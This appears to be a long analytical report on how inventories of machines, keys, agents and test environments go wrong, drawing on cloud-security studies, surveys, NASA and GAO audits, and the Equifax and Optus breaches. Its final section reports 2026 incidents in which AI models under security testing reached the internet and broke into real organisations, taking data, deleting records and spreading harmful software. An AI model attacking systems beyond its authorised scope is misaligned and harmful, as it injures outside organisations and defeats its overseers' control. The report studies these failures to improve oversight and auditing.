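Small differences between Intruder's percentages mean little, since one type of permissive rule affected 84% of AWS accounts but the whole category it belongs to affected only 83%. A copy of Andrew's article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website gives one Google Cloud figure for badly configured services as 37%, but the original gives 68%.

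The repair times are more informative. Smaller organisations fixed problems within 7 to 16 days. Organisations with 1,000 to 5,000 employees took the longest, at 35 days, while those with more than 10,000 took about 10. Andrew suggests that mid-sized companies have the complexity of large ones without the staff. In the earlier example, an agent with 1,000 runs a day and a 1 in 10,000 chance per run of using a gap has about a 50% chance of using it within 7 days and a 97% chance within 35. Gaps probably stay open for longer than the reported repair times, because these seem to start when the scanner reports a problem, and a gap may have been open for months before the company connected the scanner.

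### Why "at least one" figures mislead

Many of these figures are the percentage of organisations with at least one example of a problem. Larger organisations are more likely to have one, even if they are managed no worse. Andrew found weak access controls in 87% of organisations with up to 250 employees and 98% of those with more than 10,000. If every role in every company had the same 1% chance of being badly configured, a company with 200 roles would have an 87% chance of at least one bad role, and a company with 400 would have a 98% chance. Doubling the number of roles would therefore be enough to produce the whole increase. The largest companies probably have far more than twice as many roles as the smallest, so their error rate per role may well be lower.

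Permissive firewalls, by contrast, were less common in larger organisations. This is better evidence of a real difference in management, because a large company has more networks in which a scanner could find a bad rule.

To turn an "at least one" figure into a rate per item, one has to know how many items each organisation has. If P is the share of organisations with at least one bad item, each organisation has n items, and errors are independent and equally likely, the rate per item is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). Tenable's 65% for neglected keys on high-risk identities gives very different answers depending on n:

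| Keys of this kind per organisation | Rate per key if errors are independent | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6.5% | 65% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.65% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.065% | 65% |

The rate of neglect is lowest if each affected organisation has exactly one neglected key, and highest if all of its keys are neglected. Tenable's public summaries do not give the number of keys per organisation, so the 65% figure is compatible with neglect being either rare or widespread.

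An "at least one" figure is useful if an agent could reach everything in a company, because what matters then is whether the company has a gap anywhere. But most agents can reach only part of a network, and an engineer who plans to confine an agent to 20 machines needs the rate per machine.

*Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) reports how common takeovers of abandoned cloud resources are, both as a share of organisations and as a share of internet names. The team is mainly academic, although at least one member works for the security vendor IONIX. For three years they monitored names that belonged to large companies, governments and universities and pointed to cloud resources, a list that grew from 1.5 million names to 3.1 million. If an organisation gives up a cloud resource but leaves a name pointing to it, a stranger can take over the resource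 and publish under that name. The researchers found that this had happened to 31% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, but to only 17,698 of the monitored names, or about 0.6%.

If hijacks were independent and every name were hijacked at that rate, a company with only about 65 cloud names would have a 31% chance of at least one hijack. But hijacks cluster in certain organisations. One had more than 100 hijacked names, while the researchers detected none at 69% of the Fortune 500.

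The 0.6% is also a total over three years. If the average hijack lasted two months, roughly 1,000 names would have been under a stranger's control on any given day, or about 0.03% of the final list. A report could therefore cite 31%, 0.6% or 0.03% from the same data, but 0.03% is closest to the chance that a randomly chosen name is unsafe today.

### Names that outlive their owners

A hijacked name is much stronger evidence of an inventory error than an old key or an open port. The public record that links a name to a machine is an inventory entry, and in these cases it was a ghost entry, which still worked but pointed to something the organisation no longer had. Frieß and colleagues detected the hijacks by comparing weekly copies of each site and looking for the same new content on the pages of unrelated organisations. They notified more than 300 organisations, which confirmed the findings.

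More than a third of the hijacks lasted over 65 days, and some lasted more than a year. Intruder's customers fixed their problems much faster, most likely because a scanner had told them what to fix. The owner of a forgotten domain name gets no such warning, and the hijacker's page may look ordinary to visitors.

The researchers could count only the abandoned names that somebody had taken over, so the total must be higher. They cite an earlier study that examined 130 million names pointing to cloud addresses and found that more than 700,000 of them, about 0.5%, pointed to addresses nobody was renting. But the researchers found no hijacks in their own data that used such an address. The hijackers chose resources that were cheaper and easier to obtain, and they took none from Google Cloud, which assigns names at random. The number of weaknesses can therefore be a poor guide to harm, even when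 all of them are real errors.

Richter and colleagues found with internet-wide scans that a working system may not answer. When Frieß's team tested hijacked cloud-hosted sites, 72% replied to a ping, a basic network test, but 89% replied to a request for a web page. A company that dropped machines from its inventory because they didn't answer a ping would drop some that were still running.

Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, investigated why some kinds of record go stale so much more than others. Many services grant something to whoever proves ownership of an internet domain, such as the right to publish software under that name. If the owner later lets the domain lapse, the grant may continue. The researchers compared how often this happened under different rules:

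| What the domain's owner receives | When the service checks ownership | Grants that had outlived the ownership |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a cryptocurrency wallet, stored on a blockchain | Once | 24% |
| The right to publish under a name on Maven Central, a library of Java software | Once | 15% |
| A website certificate for a newly registered domain | When issuing it, usually for 90 days | 2.7% |
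| A link to a cryptocurrency wallet, under a newer method | At every use | None, by design |

These services differ in age and in the people who use them, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. The 2.7% probably overstates the problem for certificates in general, because new domains are unusually short-lived. The two wallet methods are more comparable because both belong to the same service. Since late 2025, more than 10,000 links made by the newer method have stopped working because the supporting record disappeared, whereas the older method would have kept them all in force.

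Expiry also worked better than cancellation. Of the 675,000 outdated certificates that ended during the study, the issuers had cancelled only 4.3%. The rest expired, after a median of about 75 days. The kind of access keys Datadog counts, like publishing rights on Maven Central, keep working until somebody removes them. That plausibly explains why so many of those keys are more than three years old, and it suggests that giving an agent a key with an expiry date would do more good than a policy of deleting unused keys.

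The Maven Central result also matters for coding agents, which could install software published by a lapsed domain's new owner. Valapu and colleagues found 214 names under which somebody had published software after the domain changed hands. The original publisher keeps its access and may have released those versions, so the finding does not show that anyone attacked these names. The study probably undercounts ownership changes, because it relied on registration dates and long gaps in a domain's use, which do not reveal direct sales.

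### Servers that offer tools to agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to outside software. An MCP server is a program that uses this standard to offer an agent tools, such as a calendar or a database search. Thousands of these servers are on the public internet, so researchers can count them without relying on a vendor's customers for data.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, 2026) found 7,973 working servers, about 41% of which offered tools to anyone who connected, with no login. This is a rate per server, so it avoids the "at least one" problem. But some owners surely intend their servers to be open, for example to provide a weather lookup tool. An outside scan cannot distinguish those servers from ones that somebody believes are private or has forgotten about.

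The servers also seem to come and go quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 640 servers in July 2026 and found that 41.6% had disappeared within three days between scans. An inventory of such servers could be badly out of date within a week. The paper attributes the turnover to rapid deployment, although some servers may only have been switched off or slow to respond.

Data from a public registry of MCP servers make temporary absence look quite plausible. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the registry's entries for 89 days. In that time, 885 entries disappeared at least once, but only 133, or 0.7% of the total, were missing at the end. Most entries that returned were unchanged.

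One study followed running servers and the other followed listings. But if even a quarter of the servers that disappeared had gone for good, about 10% of servers would have been lost in three days, compared with 0.7% of listings in three months. At those rates, a registry would soon fill up with entries for servers that no longer exist. Checking the same servers against their own listings would settle whether this happens, but nobody appears to have done so.

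In the registry study, listings went out of date mainly because entries changed, not because they were removed. This is a problem for a company that approves tools by name, because the name stays on the approved list and still works, but the tool behind it may no longer be the one somebody reviewed.

### Surveys of unknown agents

No comparable scan exists for the agents inside companies, so the evidence on how common unknown agents are comes from surveys. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, while 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year. The Alliance collected the 418 responses online from IT and security professionals in January 2026. The vendor Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the Alliance's staff analysed the answers.

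The question covered "AI agents and autonomous workflows", and the Alliance counted a respondent among the 82% if security or IT staff had discovered at least one they had not known about. A respondent could therefore answer yes because of a single automated script. Half of the 82%, or 41% of all respondents, said this had happened more than once.

If everyone answered both questions, at least 50% of respondents were confident and had also found an unknown agent, because 68% and 82% add up to 150%. The two answers are compatible. A company with 300 agents that found two unknown agents during the year already knew about more than 99% of them, so its confidence would be reasonable, and it may have found the two because its visibility was good. A company that never looks won't find any, so the 18% who had found none probably include some of the best-run companies and some of the worst. Simko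 (2026) nevertheless takes the overlap as proof of a gap between confidence and reality in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, a post on Token Security's website that goes on to recommend the company's product.

The Alliance makes a better argument when it distinguishes the visibility needed for daily work from the visibility needed for control. The company with 300 agents can run its business without knowing about two of them, but its controls do not cover those two.

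Such numbers can differ widely even between surveys by the same organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), sponsored by another security vendor, Zenity, reports a survey of 445 professionals conducted in September and November 2025. It found that 47% had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, compared with 65% in the Token Security survey a few months later. With random samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7 percentage points, so the wording, the timing or the kind of people who chose to answer must explain most of the gap. The Zenity survey also found that 54% of organisations had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, a range too wide to be very useful.

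Questions about procedures are probably more reliable than questions about confidence, because respondents can usually check whether a procedure exists. A third survey, commissioned by the identity-software company Strata, asked whether organisations kept a list of their agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 21% had a list that updated in real time and another 32% had one that did not, for a total of 53%. The respondents were different people, so the comparison with the 68% who were confident is loose, but it suggests that some of that 68% had no inventory of agents to base their confidence on.

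In the Token Security survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that their organisation fully retired them. The sponsor has an interest in low numbers, but respondents had little reason to make their own employers look careless. Without a retirement process, an agent's keys and permissions are likely to remain active after its work ends, and the data on cloud accounts suggest that many will still be active years later.

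## Audits and breach investigations: official comparisons of records with real systems

Auditors and breach investigators compare inventories with the systems they describe, which vendor scans and surveys do not do. Investigators mostly look at the few systems an intruder used. Most of the published examples come from governments.

### Checking a record in both directions

An auditor can pick entries from the inventory and look for the machines, which finds ghost entries and, if the auditor compares the details, attribute errors. The auditor can also pick machines and look for their entries, which finds omissions. Sampling from the inventory can never find an omission, however large the sample, because an unlisted machine has no entry to pick. Accountants check a warehouse in the same two ways, going from the stock list to the shelves to see whether the goods exist, and from the shelves to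 the list to see whether the list is complete.

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and an inventory of 900 entries, of which 30 are ghosts. The inventory lists 870 of the machines and omits 130. An auditor who picks 60 entries at random and looks for the machines should find about two ghosts, and might report that the inventory is 97% correct. An auditor who picks 60 machines at random and looks for their entries should find that about eight have none.

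The second check has the same difficulty as measuring coverage, because network scans, purchase invoices and login records each show only some of the machines. An auditor can partly solve this by sampling rooms instead of machines. A company without a complete list of its machines probably has a complete list of its rooms, so the auditor can pick rooms at random and trace everything plugged in there. Cloud machines can't be sampled this way. The nearest equivalent is the provider's bill, which covers whatever costs money, but only in accounts the company knows it is paying for.

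Both checks also work for permissions and network paths. An auditor can pick an approved permission and see whether the account still needs it, or pick something an account did and look for the approval. The auditor's choice of what to sample can change the result. For example, the imaginary booking company's test server would pass a check of machines in both directions but fail a check that started from connections in the traffic logs.

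### Thirteen systems at a NASA laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California builds and operates spacecraft for NASA, and the California Institute of Technology manages it under contract. In December 2018 its network had 26,714 computer systems. JPL's rules required staff to use a central database to register every device that could join the network, and allowed only registered and approved devices to connect.

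The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (2019) describes a test in which auditors tried to trace 13 systems to JPL's records. They took the systems from scans by the Department of Homeland Security and from reports of critical systems. They could not properly trace four of them to the registry of applications that outsiders can reach. After the auditors pointed this out, JPL created an entry for one system, corrected the entries for two, and cut off outside access to the fourth, which did not meet the registry's criteria. At least two of the four failures were therefore errors in existing entries, which a count of missing entries would not have included.

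Four out of 13 is 31%, but this is not an estimate for the whole laboratory, because the auditors chose the systems by judgement, using sources weighted towards critical and externally visible ones. Even if the sample had been random, four failures in 13 would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 9% to 61%. A sample this small can also miss a serious problem. If 10% of machines had no inventory entry, a random sample of 13 would include none of them about a quarter of the time. The result does show that JPL's records were wrong for some of the systems where an error was most likely to matter.

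Eight of the 11 administrators responsible for these systems told the auditors that they kept their own spreadsheets and periodically copied the information into the database. One said that the database's update function sometimes failed and that he later forgot to enter the device. Much of the missing information therefore existed, but the people who set and checked the controls did not have it. This problem is easier to fix than one caused by machines nobody knows about.

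JPL's list of exceptions was out of date too. It had 153 open waivers, each excusing a system from a security rule, and 54 belonged to employees who had left. Nine of the 13 systems had waivers between seven and 11 years old. Two of these excused a project from installing a patching program that JPL no longer used. Others still applied, including one that let administrators disable the accounts of departed staff instead of deleting them. None of the people responsible for the 13 systems could confirm that anyone had done the required annual reviews.

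The NASA Office of Inspector General reviewed the whole agency's security programme for fiscal year 2018 and found missing, incomplete and inaccurate data in security plans. It considered this a sign of a continuing weakness that earlier audits had identified.

### Counting the US government's machines

The Department of Homeland Security's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme supplies federal agencies with tools that detect the hardware and software on their networks. The department expected the programme to cost about $10.9 billion through 2031, which probably makes it one of the most expensive attempts anywhere to replace manual inventories with automatic ones.

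The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked how well the tools worked at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration (*Cybersecurity*, 2020). GAO grouped agencies by size into three groups and chose from those furthest along in acquiring the tools, so these three should have been better placed than most.

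All three agencies reported that the tools had improved their tracking and found hardware they had not known about. The tools also added new devices as soon as they connected, but did not reliably recognise devices that had already been counted. In one part of one agency's network, about 40% of devices had at least two identifiers.

Duplicate entries can hide missing machines. Suppose an agency has 10,000 machines, and its tools detect 7,000 of them and list 40% of those twice. The dashboard shows 9,800 entries, which suggests 98% coverage, but the real figure is 70%. The White House budget office has set agencies a target of reporting at least 90% of government-issued equipment through the programme, and this agency could believe it had met the target with 3,000 machines missing. Duplicates also distort capture-recapture estimates.

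The tools also had trouble recording what each device was for. The programme counts a device as authorised only if the record links it to an approved system, such as payroll or air traffic control. Without that link, the dashboard can show that a device exists but not whether it should be on the network.

| Agency | Devices linked to an approved system in the tools | Software inventory in the tools |
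|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | Most, through six main systems, with about six more to add | Updated at least every three days |
| Indian Health Service | None, because the links were in separate documents in an incompatible format | Updated every five days |
| Small Business Administration | Some, imported from a list that staff kept by hand | None, because the tools made devices crash |

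The 40% figure is strong evidence of double counting in one place, but GAO warned that its findings do not apply to federal agencies in general. GAO tested whether the tools met the programme's requirements. Unlike the NASA auditors, it did not pick real devices and look for their entries, so the audit gives no estimate of how many machines the tools missed.

GAO now lists all 15 of its recommendations as implemented, but this does not necessarily mean that the inventories are accurate. One recommendation asked the FAA to commit to a date by which it would finish linking its devices to systems, and GAO closed it once the FAA had done so. The Small Business Administration received the same recommendation and did finish the work.

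GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) followed up with a survey of 23 civilian agencies. Sixteen reported problems with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices. Seven said they had to correct data by hand before sending their annual security reports, three of them every time. Five found the programme no help at all in managing cloud machines, which are the most likely to appear and disappear between checks.

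These answers are more believable than most survey results because the agencies were reporting their own shortcomings to an auditor. Of the 23 agencies, 22 also said the programme had helped to reduce their exposure to attack, so their answers did not simply reflect hostility to it. But the figure of 16 agencies has the same weakness as the vendors' "at least one" figures, because an agency counts towards it whether it had ten duplicates or ten thousand.

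GAO noted that data problems had persisted since at least 2020 and wanted milestones for addressing them. The department accepted the recommendation but replied that data quality was a continuing daily responsibility and did not suit milestones. The department is right that correcting an inventory never ends, because the network keeps changing, but it could still set a milestone for an error rate, such as getting duplicates below 2% by a certain date. Without such a target, it is hard to tell whether the daily work is succeeding.

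### The unlisted computer

JPL also had a breach that its inspector general linked directly to the inventory. In April 2018 the laboratory discovered that an intruder had taken over an outside partner's account. The intruder had been in the network for about ten months, reached two of its three main parts, and stolen about 500 megabytes of data from 23 files. Two of the files contained export-controlled information about a Mars mission.

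According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the intruder got in by targeting a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer that someone had attached to the network without approval. JPL's policy was to deny access by default and allow only registered devices to connect. The Raspberry Pi connected anyway, so the policy was evidently an instruction to staff that no equipment enforced at that point in the network.

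JPL scanned its whole network at least once a month, so it should have run about ten scans during the intrusion. The inspector general does not explain why none of them led anyone to the device. The scans may have missed it, or they may have detected it and nobody compared the results with the database. The second failure would be much easier to fix. The report gives the length of the intrusion but not the date when someone connected the device, so it is also unclear how long the device had been missing from the database.

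JPL also had not separated its partners from one another on the shared part of the network, so the intruder could move between systems unrelated to the stolen account. One of the four systems the intruder broke into lacked a patch for a known flaw. Nine of the 11 administrators thought they no longer had to review their logs once a central system collected them, and members of the security team admitted they could not tell whether that system was receiving all the logs it should.

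JPL also had many known problems that it had not fixed. The security plans for the 13 sampled systems had a total of 5,406 unresolved security tickets, and 3,137 of these were more than 60 days old. If somebody had registered the Raspberry Pi, the security office would have had a chance to reject it. If a scan had only found a weakness in it, that might just have added another ticket to the backlog.

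Separating the partners would probably have limited the damage more than a perfect list of devices would have. But separating them requires knowing what each partner needs to reach, and JPL's records were poor on this too. NASA normally requires a security agreement for each connection between networks, with a diagram and a description of the connection's controls. The partner whose account the intruder used had only a less detailed agreement with no diagram.

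The Johnson Space Center, which handles NASA's human space flight, had no such agreement for its own connection to JPL. In May 2018 it disconnected because its staff feared that the intruder could reach their mission systems. They told the auditors that an up-to-date agreement would have shown which systems and data were at risk and whom to call. Johnson reconnected in November 2018 but still had not resumed using all the communications data by March 2019. The inspector general does not attribute the whole delay to the missing agreement, and Johnson's staff also doubted whether the data were reliable. But the episode illustrates a second problem with poor records, which is that people who don't know which systems are connected may have to disconnect far more than an incident requires.

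### Expired certificates at Equifax

The 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, affected 148 million people. Equifax's equipment for inspecting encrypted traffic had stopped working because its digital certificate, a file that lets one machine prove its identity to another, had expired. The traffic kept flowing without being inspected, including the data that the intruders were taking out.

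The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) presents the findings of the committee's Republican staff after a 14-month investigation. They found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. They reported that the most important certificate had been expired for 19 months, while a later Senate report put it at eight. Equifax noticed the suspicious traffic when its staff renewed that certificate in July 2017.

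The NCSC wants inventories to cover certificates, so this could be an inventory failure. Hundreds of certificates can expire because nobody has listed them or because nobody acts on an accurate list. The committee mainly blamed old, complicated systems and unclear lines of authority, which left a gap between making security policy and carrying it out. This suggests the second explanation is more likely. The figure of 79 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many monitoring certificates were still valid.

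The Equifax case better supports the narrower claim that a control can fail without anything appearing to break. A firewall that fails by blocking traffic soon causes complaints, but Equifax's monitoring failed by letting traffic through, so the network worked normally. The equipment was still in place, so an audit that only checked whether it existed would not have revealed the failure.

### A forgotten interface at Optus

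The Australian phone company Optus had a data breach in September 2022 that exposed customers' personal information, and two regulators have since taken it to court. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) alleges that Optus failed to protect the information between 17 and 20 September 2022. In a separate case, the privacy regulator, OAIC, alleges failings from October 2019 onwards that affected about 9.5 million people (*Australian Information Commissioner takes civil penalty action against Optus*). The details below are allegations from ACMA's case, as reported in the press.

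The customer data were on a domain that had been dormant since 2017, according to Light Reading's *Optus domain unsecured for four years led to data breach*. A programming mistake in September 2018 broke the domain's access controls. The interface for requesting data from the domain became reachable from the internet in 2020, according to TechRepublic's *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures*. It stayed reachable for two years, by which time the domain had been out of use for about five.

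According to techpartner.news' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error*, Optus noticed the coding error on its main website in August 2021 but did not detect or fix the same error on a dormant domain. It took that domain's interface offline only on 21 September 2022, after the breach.

In a statement to the court, quoted in Cyber Daily's *ACMA says coding error to blame for Optus cyber attack* (2024), ACMA attributes the failure to a coding error that Optus did not detect for four years. Treating the failure as an inventory problem is therefore an inference, supported mainly by what allegedly happened in August 2021. When a company finds a mistake in one place, it needs a good record to find out where else it runs the same code.

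A good record would also have made the problem easier to avoid. In the court documents that TechRepublic quotes, ACMA complains that Optus kept the domain running "despite the lack of any need for it". A company that knows it is running an unneeded service can switch it off without finding the bug first. Optus may have had an accurate entry for the domain that nobody acted on, in which case the failure was in management rather than in the inventory.

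### Failures chosen because they failed

Breach investigations don't cover the unlisted machines that never caused trouble. If 90% of large organisations had at least one unlisted machine, investigators would find one in about 90% of the large organisations that suffered a breach, even if unlisted machines never contributed to a breach. None of these investigations compares organisations that suffered breaches with similar ones that did not, so they cannot show that unlisted machines raise the risk.

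Hindsight adds to the problem because an investigator works backwards from the intruder's route, so any wrong record along it looks important. There may be hundreds of similar errors elsewhere in the network that get no attention. The JPL report is somewhat less prone to this because it covers the laboratory's whole security programme. Only the first of its ten recommendations is about the device inventory, although another is about the agreements that record connections.

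The same report allows a rough check on how often inventory errors matter. It describes six notable attacks on JPL between 2009 and 2018, and only the 2018 attack involved an unregistered device. Its accounts of the other five mention weak security settings, software that an administrator had not updated, a badly configured website and a previously unknown flaw, and it gives no clear cause for one. Six attacks on a single laboratory are a tiny sample, and an investigator who wasn't looking for inventory errors may have overlooked some. But the accounts suggest that wrong records are one cause of breaches among several, even at a place whose records were poor.

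Audits are less selective. GAO picked its three agencies because they were ahead with the tools, then surveyed all 23 large civilian agencies it had selected, whether or not they had suffered a breach. The NASA audit falls in between, since JPL's history of attacks helped prompt it. All of these organisations are government agencies or do government work. They tend to have old systems and many contractors, which should make their inventories worse than a typical company's, but their formal inventory rules and outside auditors should have the opposite effect. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

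The audits are therefore the better evidence that inventories are often wrong, even in organisations with rules, money and automatic tools. The breaches show that such errors can contribute to serious harm. JPL is the clearest case, Optus is a plausible one and Equifax is the weakest. Neither the audits nor the breaches show how likely a particular error is to lead to harm.

### From human intruders to AI agents

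All three breaches involved human intruders who wanted to steal something. The audit findings apply more easily to AI agents, because an audit measures how accurate a record is, not the behaviour of whoever exploits it. If a registry is wrong about four of 13 systems, those errors are the same whether a thief or a coding agent accesses the systems.

A company's agent starts inside the network with a working account, while an intruder usually has to find a way in. According to the allegations, the Optus interface's access controls stopped working in 2018, and the interface became reachable from the internet in 2020. An agent on the internal network might therefore have been able to use it before outsiders could. Many scans look for unlisted systems only from the outside, so they could miss the ones most relevant to an organisation's agents.

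An intruder also searches for valuable data and will go out of their way to reach it. An agent that is only doing its job is more likely to run into gaps close to its task, such as a forgotten program on the server where it works. Breach reports therefore probably give too much weight to gaps that lead to valuable data, and contain little about the ordinary ones that an agent might use by accident. They would be a better guide to an agent that was deliberately looking for a way out.

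An agent may be easier to detect than the JPL intruder, who used someone else's account and stayed hidden for ten months. An agent normally works under its own account, and the company knows when each run starts and ends. This advantage disappears if the agent shares an account with people or other programs. Detection also depends on somebody reading the logs, which most of the administrators in JPL's sample had stopped doing.

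Agents also make the second direction of an audit easier. Unlike a company's machines, the actions an agent took last month can all be in one log, so an auditor can draw a random sample of them, then look for a record of the permission that allowed each one and the path it used. If 5% of the actions had no matching record, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The sample could still miss rare actions, so the auditor should check every connection to an outside address and every deletion. The log also has to come from a source other than the agent's own account, such as the network equipment or the services it used.

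## AI test environments recorded as offline: the 2026 incident reports

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared the logs of its security tests with its own description of them. According to the description, the models had no internet access, but in six test runs a model had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. OpenAI, Meta and Google have since confirmed similar incidents. All of them happened in evaluation environments (the machines and networks in which developers test a model before release) run by one supplier, the security-testing firm Irregular.

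In the 2026 incidents, unlike those at JPL, Equifax and Optus, AI agents caused the damage, and the main fault in the record was a simple attribute error, with online machines listed as offline.

### Tests that relied on isolation

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester gives a model a fictional scenario and asks it to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers want to know before release how much a model could help a criminal, so they switch off some of the filters that would block hacking in the finished product. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

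The isolation also took the place of explicit limits on what Claude could attack. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. On an isolated network this would hardly matter, because every machine Claude could reach would be part of the exercise. Once the connection was open, the same instructions allowed Claude to treat any machine on the internet as a target.

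An inventory error usually misleads only the people who set the controls. In this case, the engineers relied on the error when they left the filters off, but it also appeared in the agent's instructions, so the model could use it as a reason to treat real machines as simulated.

### What each developer reported

Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident at the software platform Hugging Face. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection. It told Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

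In one incident, the model got into a company's live database. According to Anthropic's follow-up report in September, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, the model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and it then entered a security company's systems. In the third, the model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

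OpenAI learned of its incident from Irregular on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models, too, were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and that one of them broke into a real website. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's data, but its audit was still under way. OpenAI's statement does not include the date of the test, so it is unclear how long the incident went unnoticed.

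Meta's incident involved Muse Spark 1.1, a model it had not yet released. During a test in early July, the model accessed information on an outside website and changed the site's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Meta's security staff reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that the company promised a full retrospective when it confirmed the incident in August. A letter of 7 August from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) explains that nobody had blocked the connection, though it also says the model had "gained unauthorized internet access", which suggests an escape.

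On 18 September, Google became the fourth developer known to have had such an incident. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May and stopped each time it realised that the company was real. It reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google had known about the incidents since July. It confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, and said it had not thought they warranted disclosure because they did no harm (Willison, 2026, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*).

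In all four cases the environment had internet access:

| Developer | What the record stated | Known dates | How the developer found out | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts stated that there was no internet access | January to July 2026 | Its own search of test logs, in July and August | Intrusions at several organisations, with data taken and records deleted |
| OpenAI | Instructions stated that there was no internet access | Not published | Irregular told it on 29 July | Intrusion at one website |
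| Meta | Irregular was meant to block internet access | Early July 2026 | Probably from Irregular in late July | Information accessed and a website's database changed |
| Google | The model was not supposed to be able to get online | May 2026 | Irregular told it in late July | Intrusions at three companies, reportedly with no data taken |

As far as the published accounts show, Anthropic's search led to all of these discoveries. Irregular seems to have learned of the problem from Anthropic, and it then told the other developers. Anthropic had started looking only because of the Hugging Face incident, which was unrelated to Irregular. Without that incident, the connection might have stayed open much longer.

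The earliest known incident dates from January, so environments recorded as offline had internet access on at least some occasions over about six months. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the firm fixed the problem the same day. But nobody had noticed it for months. Each affected Claude run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, probably long enough for anyone watching the network traffic to step in. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps others manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov she was surprised the developers had not monitored the tests in real time.

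### How Anthropic searched for affected runs

To find the incidents, Anthropic needed a list of the test runs that could have reached the internet. It could not take the list from its records, which had turned out to be wrong, so it used an AI agent to search for candidates and arrived at 141,006 runs. Its July report described these as the runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, so a reader could easily have taken the list to be complete.

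In August, Anthropic was collecting transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did, to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It found a set of runs that also had internet access but that the earlier search had missed. It scanned them and found one more incident, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused in January 2026. The earliest of the other three incidents was in April, so the omission had made the problem seem to start about three months later than it did.

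A second list, drawn up for a different purpose, exposed this gap. Anthropic could not have found it by reading the 141,006 runs more carefully, just as an auditor who samples from an inventory cannot find an unlisted machine.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. The transcripts covered training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

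The second search was better mainly because it looked for traces of internet access in runs of every kind, including those that nobody suspected. The July list contained only the runs that Anthropic thought could have reached the internet.

The result is still less conclusive than the figure of 481 million makes it seem. Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search, because a search that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it began. A run whose transcript contained no sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage, although network logs might have shown the access. The search could cover only transcripts that Anthropic had, and outside testers also run Claude on their own machines.

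Milder incidents may also remain. In October, Anthropic described further activity by its agents on outside websites. According to a New York Times report that Willison quotes, this included 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form. It is unclear whether anyone had recorded those agents as offline. This activity does not contradict the September result, which concerned only incidents as serious as the first four.

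METR is to investigate the four incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two can extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. It did publish *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review covers a different document. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. The evidence that there were only four serious incidents therefore still comes from Anthropic alone.

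### A fictional company with a real company's name

Irregular made a second error in one of its scenarios, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, its engineers chose a company name they believed to be fictional, but it matched a real domain.

The instructions gave the models the simulated company's name and internal addresses. In the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they targeted the real domain instead. Claude did so in four runs, each time after it had trouble reaching the simulated target.

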